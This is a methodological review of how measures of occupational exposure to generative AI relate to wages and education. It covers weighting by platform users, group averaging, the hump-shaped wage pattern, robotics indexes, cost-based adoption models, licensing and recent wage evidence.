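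Measures built from chat records contain a second kind of weighting, because a platform's users are not a cross-section of workers. Weighting occupations by employment in the final comparison doesn't remove it. Yin and Ogut tried to remove it from the scores themselves. For each occupation they calculated a representation ratio:

representation ratio = share of the platform's conversations ÷ share of employment

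adjusted score = original score ÷ representation ratio

For consumer conversations with Claude, the ratio is about 9.4 for computing jobs (32% ÷ 3.4%) and 0.08 for food preparation (0.7% ÷ 8.8%). The adjustment therefore divides computing scores by about nine and multiplies food preparation scores by more than twelve.

Yin and Ogut tested how the adjustment changes links between exposure and employment. In the original data, occupations with observed exposure one standard deviation higher had projected job growth 0.70 percentage points lower, compared with 0.38 points lower after the adjustment. In their own estimates of employment changes after 2022, the adjustment shrank the effect by 93% for Claude and 42% for Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole.

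These results concern jobs, not pay, but they matter for the wage gradient because Yin and Ogut also found that a platform's mix of users is related to wages and education. The adjustment can overcorrect. Programmers may use Claude heavily because it is especially good at programming, and dividing by the representation ratio removes that real difference along with the bias. Yin and Ogut treat the original and adjusted estimates as the ends of a range, which is reasonable if the tasks people bring to a platform are skewed in the same direction as the occupations.

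### The most exposed against the least exposed

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared the two ends of the exposure scale rather than using every occupation, and found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than workers with zero exposure. They chose these groups to look for unemployment, assuming that AI would affect the most exposed workers first. Leaving out the middle makes sense for that purpose, but when measuring the wage gradient it can hide where on the exposure scale the best-paid workers fall.

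In workforce A, the most exposed quarter of workers are all clerks, who earn $40,000, and the least exposed are cleaners, who earn $30,000. The exposed group earns a third more, even though the correlation between pay and score is only 0.03. The comparison leaves out the managers and analysts, who earn far more than either group.

Frank and colleagues' data show the same problem with real occupations. The median wage (in 2015 dollars) was $38,575 for occupations with predicted exposure below 0.1 and $54,510 for those above 0.7, a gap of 41%. But the highest median wage, $75,302, was for occupations with exposure between 0.4 and 0.5. Comparing only the two ends would suggest that the most exposed occupations pay best, when their median wage was 28% lower than this middle group's.

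### Averages hide the spread within groups

Averaging occupations into broad families makes relationships look stronger, which is why Copilot scores agree more closely with the 2023 predictions across the 22 broad groups (0.91) than across individual occupations (0.73). Some of this gain is real, because random errors in the scores partly cancel out in an average. But averaging also hides real differences between occupations. Hosts and hostesses have a Copilot score of 0.37 and dishwashers 0.02, but the average for their group, food preparation and serving, is 0.18.

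Grouping occupations into families can greatly change a wage correlation. In an extreme case, workforce A has only two families, one of clerks, analysts and managers and the other of cleaners and electricians. The desk family earns $56,250 on average and has an exposure score of 0.33, while the manual family earns $45,000 and scores 0.08. The correlation *r* rises from 0.03 to 1 because a straight line always fits two points exactly.

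Grouping occupations by wage also raises the correlation. Across Frank and colleagues' ten wage groups, the correlation between average exposure and the logarithm of the median wage is about 0.93, compared with 0.417 across the 767 individual occupations.

The unemployment records that Frank and colleagues used list only a claimant's major occupational group, so they had to average exposure across each group. They weighted detailed occupations equally because they wanted to describe the kinds of work in a group, not its current mix of workers. This suits their question, but it gives historians as much influence on the average as a much larger occupation in the same group.

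A study of detailed occupations can separate differences between occupational families from differences within them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) did this for working conditions across 754 occupations. Occupations more exposed to language models had fewer unpleasant or dangerous conditions, with a coefficient of −0.674. When the researchers compared occupations only with others in the same family, the coefficient was −0.350. About half of the association therefore came from differences between families, such as office work and construction.

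Weighting brought the overall coefficient closer to zero, from −0.350 to −0.285, but strengthened the association with dull work. A similar split for wages would show how much of the gradient comes from the difference between desk and manual jobs.

### A straight line through a hump

Predicted exposure rises with pay for most of the wage scale, then falls. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note this pattern in Webb's results and those of Eloundou and colleagues. Across Frank and colleagues' ten wage groups, average exposure rises from 0.18 in the lowest-paid group to 0.50 in the ninth, then drops to 0.45 in the highest-paid group.

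A straight line fitted to the ten averages in order predicts 0.45 for the ninth group and 0.49 for the tenth, almost the reverse of the actual figures. The line follows the general trend but is wrong at the top of the scale, where predictions and records of use differ most for well-paid professionals.

Removing the best-paid occupations is one way to check whether exposure rises with pay and then falls at the top. In the 2025 version of the Copilot study, the weighted correlation between pay and Copilot scores rose from 0.07 to 0.13 without the top tenth of earners. (The October 2026 version also reports 0.13, but with those earners included.) The rise suggests that low scores among surgeons and other highly paid workers were hiding a modest tendency for scores to increase with pay among everyone else. But the second figure describes only the remaining workers, and 0.13 is still weak, so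 a dip at the top explains only a little of why Copilot scores track pay so poorly.

Wide groups can also hide a drop in exposure. Mouchel and colleagues sorted workers, not occupations, into fifths by pay, and found that average exposure in the 2023 ratings was highest in the best-paid fifth. By Frank and colleagues' employment figures, that fifth covers roughly the top two and a half of their ten occupational groups, so it combines the peak in exposure with the drop that follows it.

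### Reducing schooling to one level

Tomlinson and colleagues also simplified the education data by keeping only the most common answer for each occupation, although O\*NET's surveys give a range of answers for occupations such as economists.

Three invented occupations show how much this can matter:

| Occupation | Say a bachelor's degree | Say a high school diploma | Workers (millions) | Score |
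|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agents | 52% | 48% | 3 | 0.22 |
| Booking agents | 48% | 52% | 3 | 0.20 |
| Researchers | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.40 |

When occupations are grouped by the most common answer, claims agents and researchers both fall at the bachelor's level and booking agents at the high school level, although claims agents are much more like booking agents than researchers. Weighted by employment, average exposure is 0.25 at the bachelor's level and 0.20 at the high school level.

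If three in every hundred claims agents changed their answer from a degree to a diploma, the whole occupation would move from the bachelor's group to the high school group. The bachelor's average would rise to 0.40 and the high school average would be 0.21, so the gap between them would grow from 0.05 to 0.19 even though no occupation's exposure score had changed. If the researchers instead used the percentage who say a degree is necessary, the same change in answers would move claims agents from 52 to 49 percent and barely affect the gradient.

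## Why pay and schooling sort occupations only loosely

Researchers' choices of weights and comparison groups can enlarge or shrink the wage gradient, but none makes pay a close guide to exposure. This is mainly because generative AI works on information, and many low-paid jobs, like many high-paid ones, consist of information work. Information jobs also differ in how routine they are, what it costs to use AI for them, and what rules govern them. Wages depend on many things besides the tasks in a job.

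### Information work and physical work

A clerk who answers customers' letters and an analyst who writes market reports both work with text that a language model can read and produce. Cleaners and surgeons do physical work that it can't do. If exposure depends on whether a job involves handling information or doing physical work, it rises with pay only because information jobs pay more on average.

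Robots work on objects, so exposure to them should fall as pay and schooling rise, and this can be tested. In *How exposed is work to robotics*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) built a robotics index for 774 US occupations. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, with more weight on the abilities the job relies on most. The Felten index of AI exposure is built similarly but starts from uses of AI.

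Robotics exposure does fall with pay and schooling. The lowest-paid twentieth of occupations scored 0.23 standard deviations above the average occupation, and the highest-paid twentieth scored 0.65 below it. From the occupations that require the least schooling to those that require the most, the score fell from 0.85 above average to 1.22 below. The Felten index tends to rise on both scales. Across 22 job families, the two indexes give almost opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.93:

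| Job family | Workers (millions) | Robotics exposure | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | 9.0 | −1.03 | 1.19 |
| Management | 10.5 | −0.92 | 1.01 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sales | 12.1 | −1.00 | 0.62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 7.9 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Building and grounds maintenance | 4.5 | 0.69 | −1.12 |
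| Construction and extraction | 6.3 | 1.12 | −1.33 |

Office and sales jobs score much closer to management than to food service on both indexes, although their pay is closer to that of food service. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom earn high wages, score near the average on both because their work mixes records and diagnosis with physical care.

Robotics exposure has a rank correlation of −0.71 with required schooling but only −0.42 with wages. Schooling therefore separates physical work from information work better than pay does. Lower-paid work tends to be more physical, but airline pilots are among the 20 occupations most exposed to robotics and telemarketers are among the three least exposed.

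The near-perfect reversal is less impressive than it looks because both indexes average over the same 52 abilities. A job that puts more weight on manual abilities necessarily puts less on verbal ones. The robotics scores also measure what robots could do if current research succeeds, which Sartor and colleagues call an upper bound.

Tests of AI's answers give more direct support. Sartor and colleagues draw on a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which people with relevant experience judged whether AI's answers to O\*NET tasks were good enough to use. The share of tasks on which AI could save at least a tenth of the time varied fivefold across job families. The share of answers the judges accepted varied much less, from 49.8% to 69.0%. Multiplying the two shares gives the portion of a family's tasks that AI can do acceptably, which ranges from 12% in construction to 52% in computing.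 Most of that variation comes from differences in how many tasks a language model can help with.

The divide does not explain everything. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, some manual workers, such as construction equipment operators, reported using AI far more than their exposure scores predicted. The divide also does not explain why 80% of public relations specialists use AI but only 8% of receptionists do, since both jobs consist largely of communication.

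### Routine and expert information work

Pay in information jobs varies widely with the expertise they need, so a measure that rates clerks as more exposed than professionals will show a weaker wage gradient than one that does the reverse. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) shows this effect by applying three exposure indexes to the same Indian graduates. Mishra matched the indexes to occupations in the country's 2025 labor force survey, which covers about 83,000 employed graduates. For the roughly 46,000 in regular salaried jobs, he estimated how earnings change with exposure, controlling for age, sex and district.

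Graduates earned 20.0 log points (about 22%) more for each standard deviation of exposure on the Felten index, which is based on abilities. The difference was 18.4 log points (about 20%) on the human-rated beta of Eloundou and colleagues. It was 4.7 log points on the International Labour Organization's index, which ranks clerical work as most exposed, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

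The last result hides a curve. When Mishra allowed for one, earnings followed this formula, in which the score is in standard deviations from the average occupation group:

change in log earnings = 0.189 × score − 0.090 × score²

Earnings peak where the score is 0.189 ÷ (2 × 0.090), or about 1.05. The formula implies the following differences from a job with an average score:

| Score on the International Labour Organization's index | Earnings compared with a job of average exposure |
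|---|---|
| −1 | 24% lower |
| 0 | The same |
| 1 | 10% higher |
| 2 | 2% higher |
| 2.78 (the maximum) | 16% lower |

Few occupations have scores near the maximum, so the last figure is rough. Mishra attributes the decline to routine clerical jobs, which are the easiest to automate. In US data, occupations where people mostly use Claude as an assistant pay more than those where they hand over whole tasks, which is consistent with Mishra's explanation.

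Mishra inferred how routine each job is from the kinds of occupations at the top of the index, rather than measuring it. Eloundou and colleagues' beta also gives many clerical jobs high scores, yet it rises with earnings. The three indexes rank occupations similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92, so a fairly small difference in how they score clerical jobs is enough to remove most of the earnings gradient.

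Two of the indexes describe American jobs, and an Indian job with the same title may involve less computer work. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) found that workers' exposure is higher in countries and industries that use more information technology. The International Labour Organization's index avoids this problem because its raters did not start from American tasks.

More schooling usually goes with more exposure, but in the Indian data about 18% of employed graduates work in farming or in elementary occupations, such as construction labor, where exposure is close to zero on all three indexes. The share is 12% in the mostly upper-caste reference group, 25% among Scheduled Castes and 32% among Scheduled Tribes. The latter two are official categories for historically excluded groups.

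### When AI is worth its cost

Exposure scores describe what AI can do, but an employer also has to consider what AI costs and what the worker already does for the wage. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, built a model around this comparison. They distinguish absolute advantage, which is how well AI does a task, from comparative advantage, which is how well it does the task for its cost relative to a particular worker. In simplified form, AI use pays off when:

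AI's output per hour ÷ AI's cost per hour > worker's output per hour ÷ worker's hourly wage

An exposure score captures only the first of these four quantities. Suppose AI can summarize 20 reports an hour, and that software, setup and checking cost €80 for that hour. AI then produces 0.25 reports per euro. Two invented workers do the same task:

| Worker | Reports per hour | Hourly wage | Reports per euro | Is AI cheaper? |
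|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 6 | €20 | 0.30 | No |
| Consultant | 12 | €60 | 0.20 | Yes |

The task has the same exposure in both jobs, but AI is worth using only for the consultant. If the consultant could summarize 18 reports an hour, that would be 0.30 reports per euro of pay, and AI would no longer be cheaper. Higher productivity offsets the effect of higher pay, so use of AI rises with pay only where pay rises faster than productivity at the tasks AI can do.

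Lindenlaub and colleagues tested the idea with a representative survey of German employees, linked to worker and workplace data. They estimated how productive workers are at each task relative to their pay and converted existing exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity. They then inferred AI's cost for each task from where workers had adopted it. The resulting index accounted for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. The index and exposure alone gave substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

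The improvement is large, but part of it probably comes from the method. If few people use AI for a task, the researchers infer that its cost is high, and the high cost then helps the index predict low use. The US survey has a similar weakness, because its barriers to adoption are also inferred from adoption.

The model also assumes that someone compares the cost of AI with the wage bill. In Germany, employees often decide for themselves whether to use AI. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a German research institute's summary of survey results, reports that more than half of employees use AI at work and that their employers did not provide most of the applications they use. An employee who uses a chatbot to finish early saves time but earns the same wage. The decision to use AI may then depend more on the time saved than on the worker's cost to the firm.

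### Licenses, liability and confidential records

Legal and medical rules are a common explanation for low AI use among some of the best-paid workers. For the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation*, researchers calculated a ratio like the one Yin and Ogut used, in which 1 means that a group's share of Claude use matches its share of US employment:

| Group | Claude use relative to employment |
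|---|---|
| Writers and media professionals | 12 |
| Postsecondary teachers | 5.5 |
| Lawyers | 0.7 |
| School teachers | 0.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.2 |
| Business operations specialists | 0.2 |

Lawyers, school teachers and healthcare practitioners usually need a license, while writers and college teachers usually don't, so the first five rows fit the explanation. Business operations specialists don't fit it, because most need no license but their ratio is as low as that of healthcare practitioners. The ratios also share the weaknesses of other measures built from chat records.

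In legal work, it is hard to separate the effects of rules from the effects of the quality of AI's work. In the evaluations that Sartor and colleagues used, AI could save time on 85% of legal tasks, but evaluators accepted only 49.8% of its answers, the lowest rate of any job family. AI could therefore do about 42% of legal tasks acceptably. Legal occupations rank second among the 22 job families on the Felten index but tenth on this measure.

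Lawyers may therefore use AI less than predicted because its answers are often not good enough. Liability could also help explain the low acceptance rate, since a small error in a contract can cost a client a great deal. The evaluations pool 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. The average acceptance rate was about 60%, and the best models had reached roughly 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Better models would remove the quality problem, but they wouldn't change who is legally responsible for a contract or a prescription.

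Confidential data can restrict AI use in much lower-paid jobs. Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors to explain why medical secretaries use AI much less than predicted. Clerical workers may also use AI less because they have little control over their own tasks, which is associated with lower use. German employees often use their own AI tools when their employer doesn't provide one, but this is probably harder for a receptionist working in a patient database than for a consultant editing a draft.

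These restrictions weaken the rise in AI use with pay at the top of the wage scale by reducing use among doctors and lawyers, but they make the overall rise steeper by reducing use among clerks. The effect on clerks should matter more when occupations are weighted by employment, because the office and administrative family has 17.4 million workers, compared with 9.2 million in the legal and healthcare practitioner families together. This helps explain why surveys of workers show a stronger rise with pay than the Copilot scores, in which clerical jobs rank high.

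### What else sets pay

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not match wages closely, because employers pay for things that have little to do with AI. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimated how American wages depend on skills, using career data from a national survey that has followed the same people since 1979. After they separated what an occupation itself pays from what its workers earn because of their own skills, the skills that an occupation requires accounted for about 73% of the differences in what occupations pay. Other causes accounted for the rest.

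Their estimates also show that the labor market rewards skills that generative AI lacks. The table gives the rise in a worker's productivity, and so in pay, that goes with a 1% higher level of each skill:

| Skill | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| Math | 0.79% |
| Social | 0.55% |
| Verbal | 0.36% |
| Manual | 0.33% |
| Technical | 0.22% |

Manual skill earns almost as much as verbal skill, and the difference is within the margin of error. Language models can supply much of the verbal skill in a job but almost none of the manual skill. A mechanic and a copywriter can therefore earn the same wage but have very different exposure. The estimate for manual skill comes from written tests on mechanics and car repair, so it doesn't measure dexterity directly.

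Employers also pay for schooling and experience, and the two relate to exposure in different ways. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares the quarter of US workers in the occupations most exposed on the Felten index with the quarter in the least exposed. Before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed group had 3.6 more years of schooling on average, and each additional year of schooling within an occupation was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in that group and 1.7 in the least exposed group.

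Average experience was nearly the same in exposed and unexposed occupations, but experience raises pay in both. In exposed occupations, a worker with 25 years of experience earned about 31% more than one with five years. In unexposed occupations, the difference was about 13%. An occupation with many experienced workers can therefore pay more than one with many recent graduates, even if AI could do the same share of the work in both.

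Employers may pay more for schooling even when the work does not require it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues acknowledge that employers may treat a degree partly as a signal of ability. Two jobs with similar tasks and exposure can then pay differently because only one employer screens applicants by degree.

Working conditions can also weaken the link between pay and exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* found that occupations more exposed to language models tend to be less dirty and dangerous. If employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, they raise wages in less exposed work. Social barriers may also affect what exposed work pays. In Mishra's Indian data, the earnings gain from a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was 4.3 log points smaller for Scheduled Caste graduates than for upper-caste graduates, and 7.8 log points smaller for Scheduled Tribe graduates. Both estimates are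 borderline significant, and Mishra does not rely on them.

### How the gradient could move

Most studies compare exposure with wages and education requirements from before AI could have changed either, and both could now shift. Althoff and Reichardt argue that AI makes tasks easier as well as faster, so that people with less skill can do them. They call this simplification. They had language models estimate the effect for each task under moderate AI progress, and the most common change was a drop of one step on a seven-step scale of required skill.

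Job postings suggest that the change has begun. Althoff and Reichardt measured how much specialized vocabulary postings contain. Before 2022, this measure followed the same trend in occupations with more predicted simplification as in the rest. By early 2026, it had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations, relative to other occupations, in occupations one standard deviation higher on predicted simplification. But employers may also have changed how they write postings, perhaps with AI's help. O\*NET's Job Zones would be slow to reflect a real fall in requirements.

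When a job requires less skill, more people can compete for it, so its pay falls relative to other jobs. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, moderate AI progress reduces the ratio between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles by 24%, compared with 13% for slow progress and 33% for rapid progress. The moderate figure falls to 15% once the model includes the higher costs less-educated workers face in adopting AI. These reductions depend on AI simplifying tasks so that they require less skill. If AI only sped up tasks or took them over, inequality in the model would rise slightly.

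Exposed, well-paid occupations would lose some of their pay advantage under this forecast, which would weaken the wage gradient even if the tasks AI can do stayed the same. But the model also predicts a large decline in administrative work. Low-paid clerks with high scores are a major reason for the weak employment-weighted correlation between pay and Copilot scores, so a smaller clerical workforce would strengthen that correlation. The forecast does not show which effect would be larger, and the model leaves out unemployment.

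Althoff and Reichardt cite radiologists as an occupation that already fits the model. Between 2016 and 2024, radiologists' employment grew faster than employment across all occupations (23.2% compared with 9.8%), while their wages grew more slowly (30.1% compared with 36.9%). But most of that period came before generative AI, and an aging population could also have raised demand for scans.

Recent wage data are a better test. Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the Current Population Survey from 2018 to June 2026 to track how pay varies with schooling within occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the pay gain from a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones. Four years of schooling had been associated with about 35% higher pay in exposed occupations, and a decline of this size would reduce that to about 32%.

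The return to experience also changed. An additional year of experience became worth 0.26 log points more for workers three years into their careers and 0.12 log points less for those with 25 years. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easier to get, which raises the value of judgment gained in practice but lowers the value of long experience with older methods. The wage data can't show whether that is the cause, because if employers had cut jobs for young workers and kept the most able, the pay of those who remained would also have risen.

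The estimated fall in the return to schooling depends on how researchers treat very high earners. The survey doesn't record their exact pay, and in April 2023 the Census Bureau began to replace it with a higher figure than before. This affects 11.5% of observations in exposed occupations and 0.7% in unexposed ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these earnings as unknown amounts above a limit, and applying one limit to all years gave nearly the same estimate, −0.53. When they treated the new Census figures as exact pay, the estimated fall in later years was smaller. Another 2026 paper, by Absawy, uses the same survey and reports that the education premium rose.

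Even if the decline is real, it has so far changed little. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that a worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earns 3.2 log points less than they would have without the change. Before ChatGPT, the average wage gap between exposed and unexposed occupations was 65 log points.
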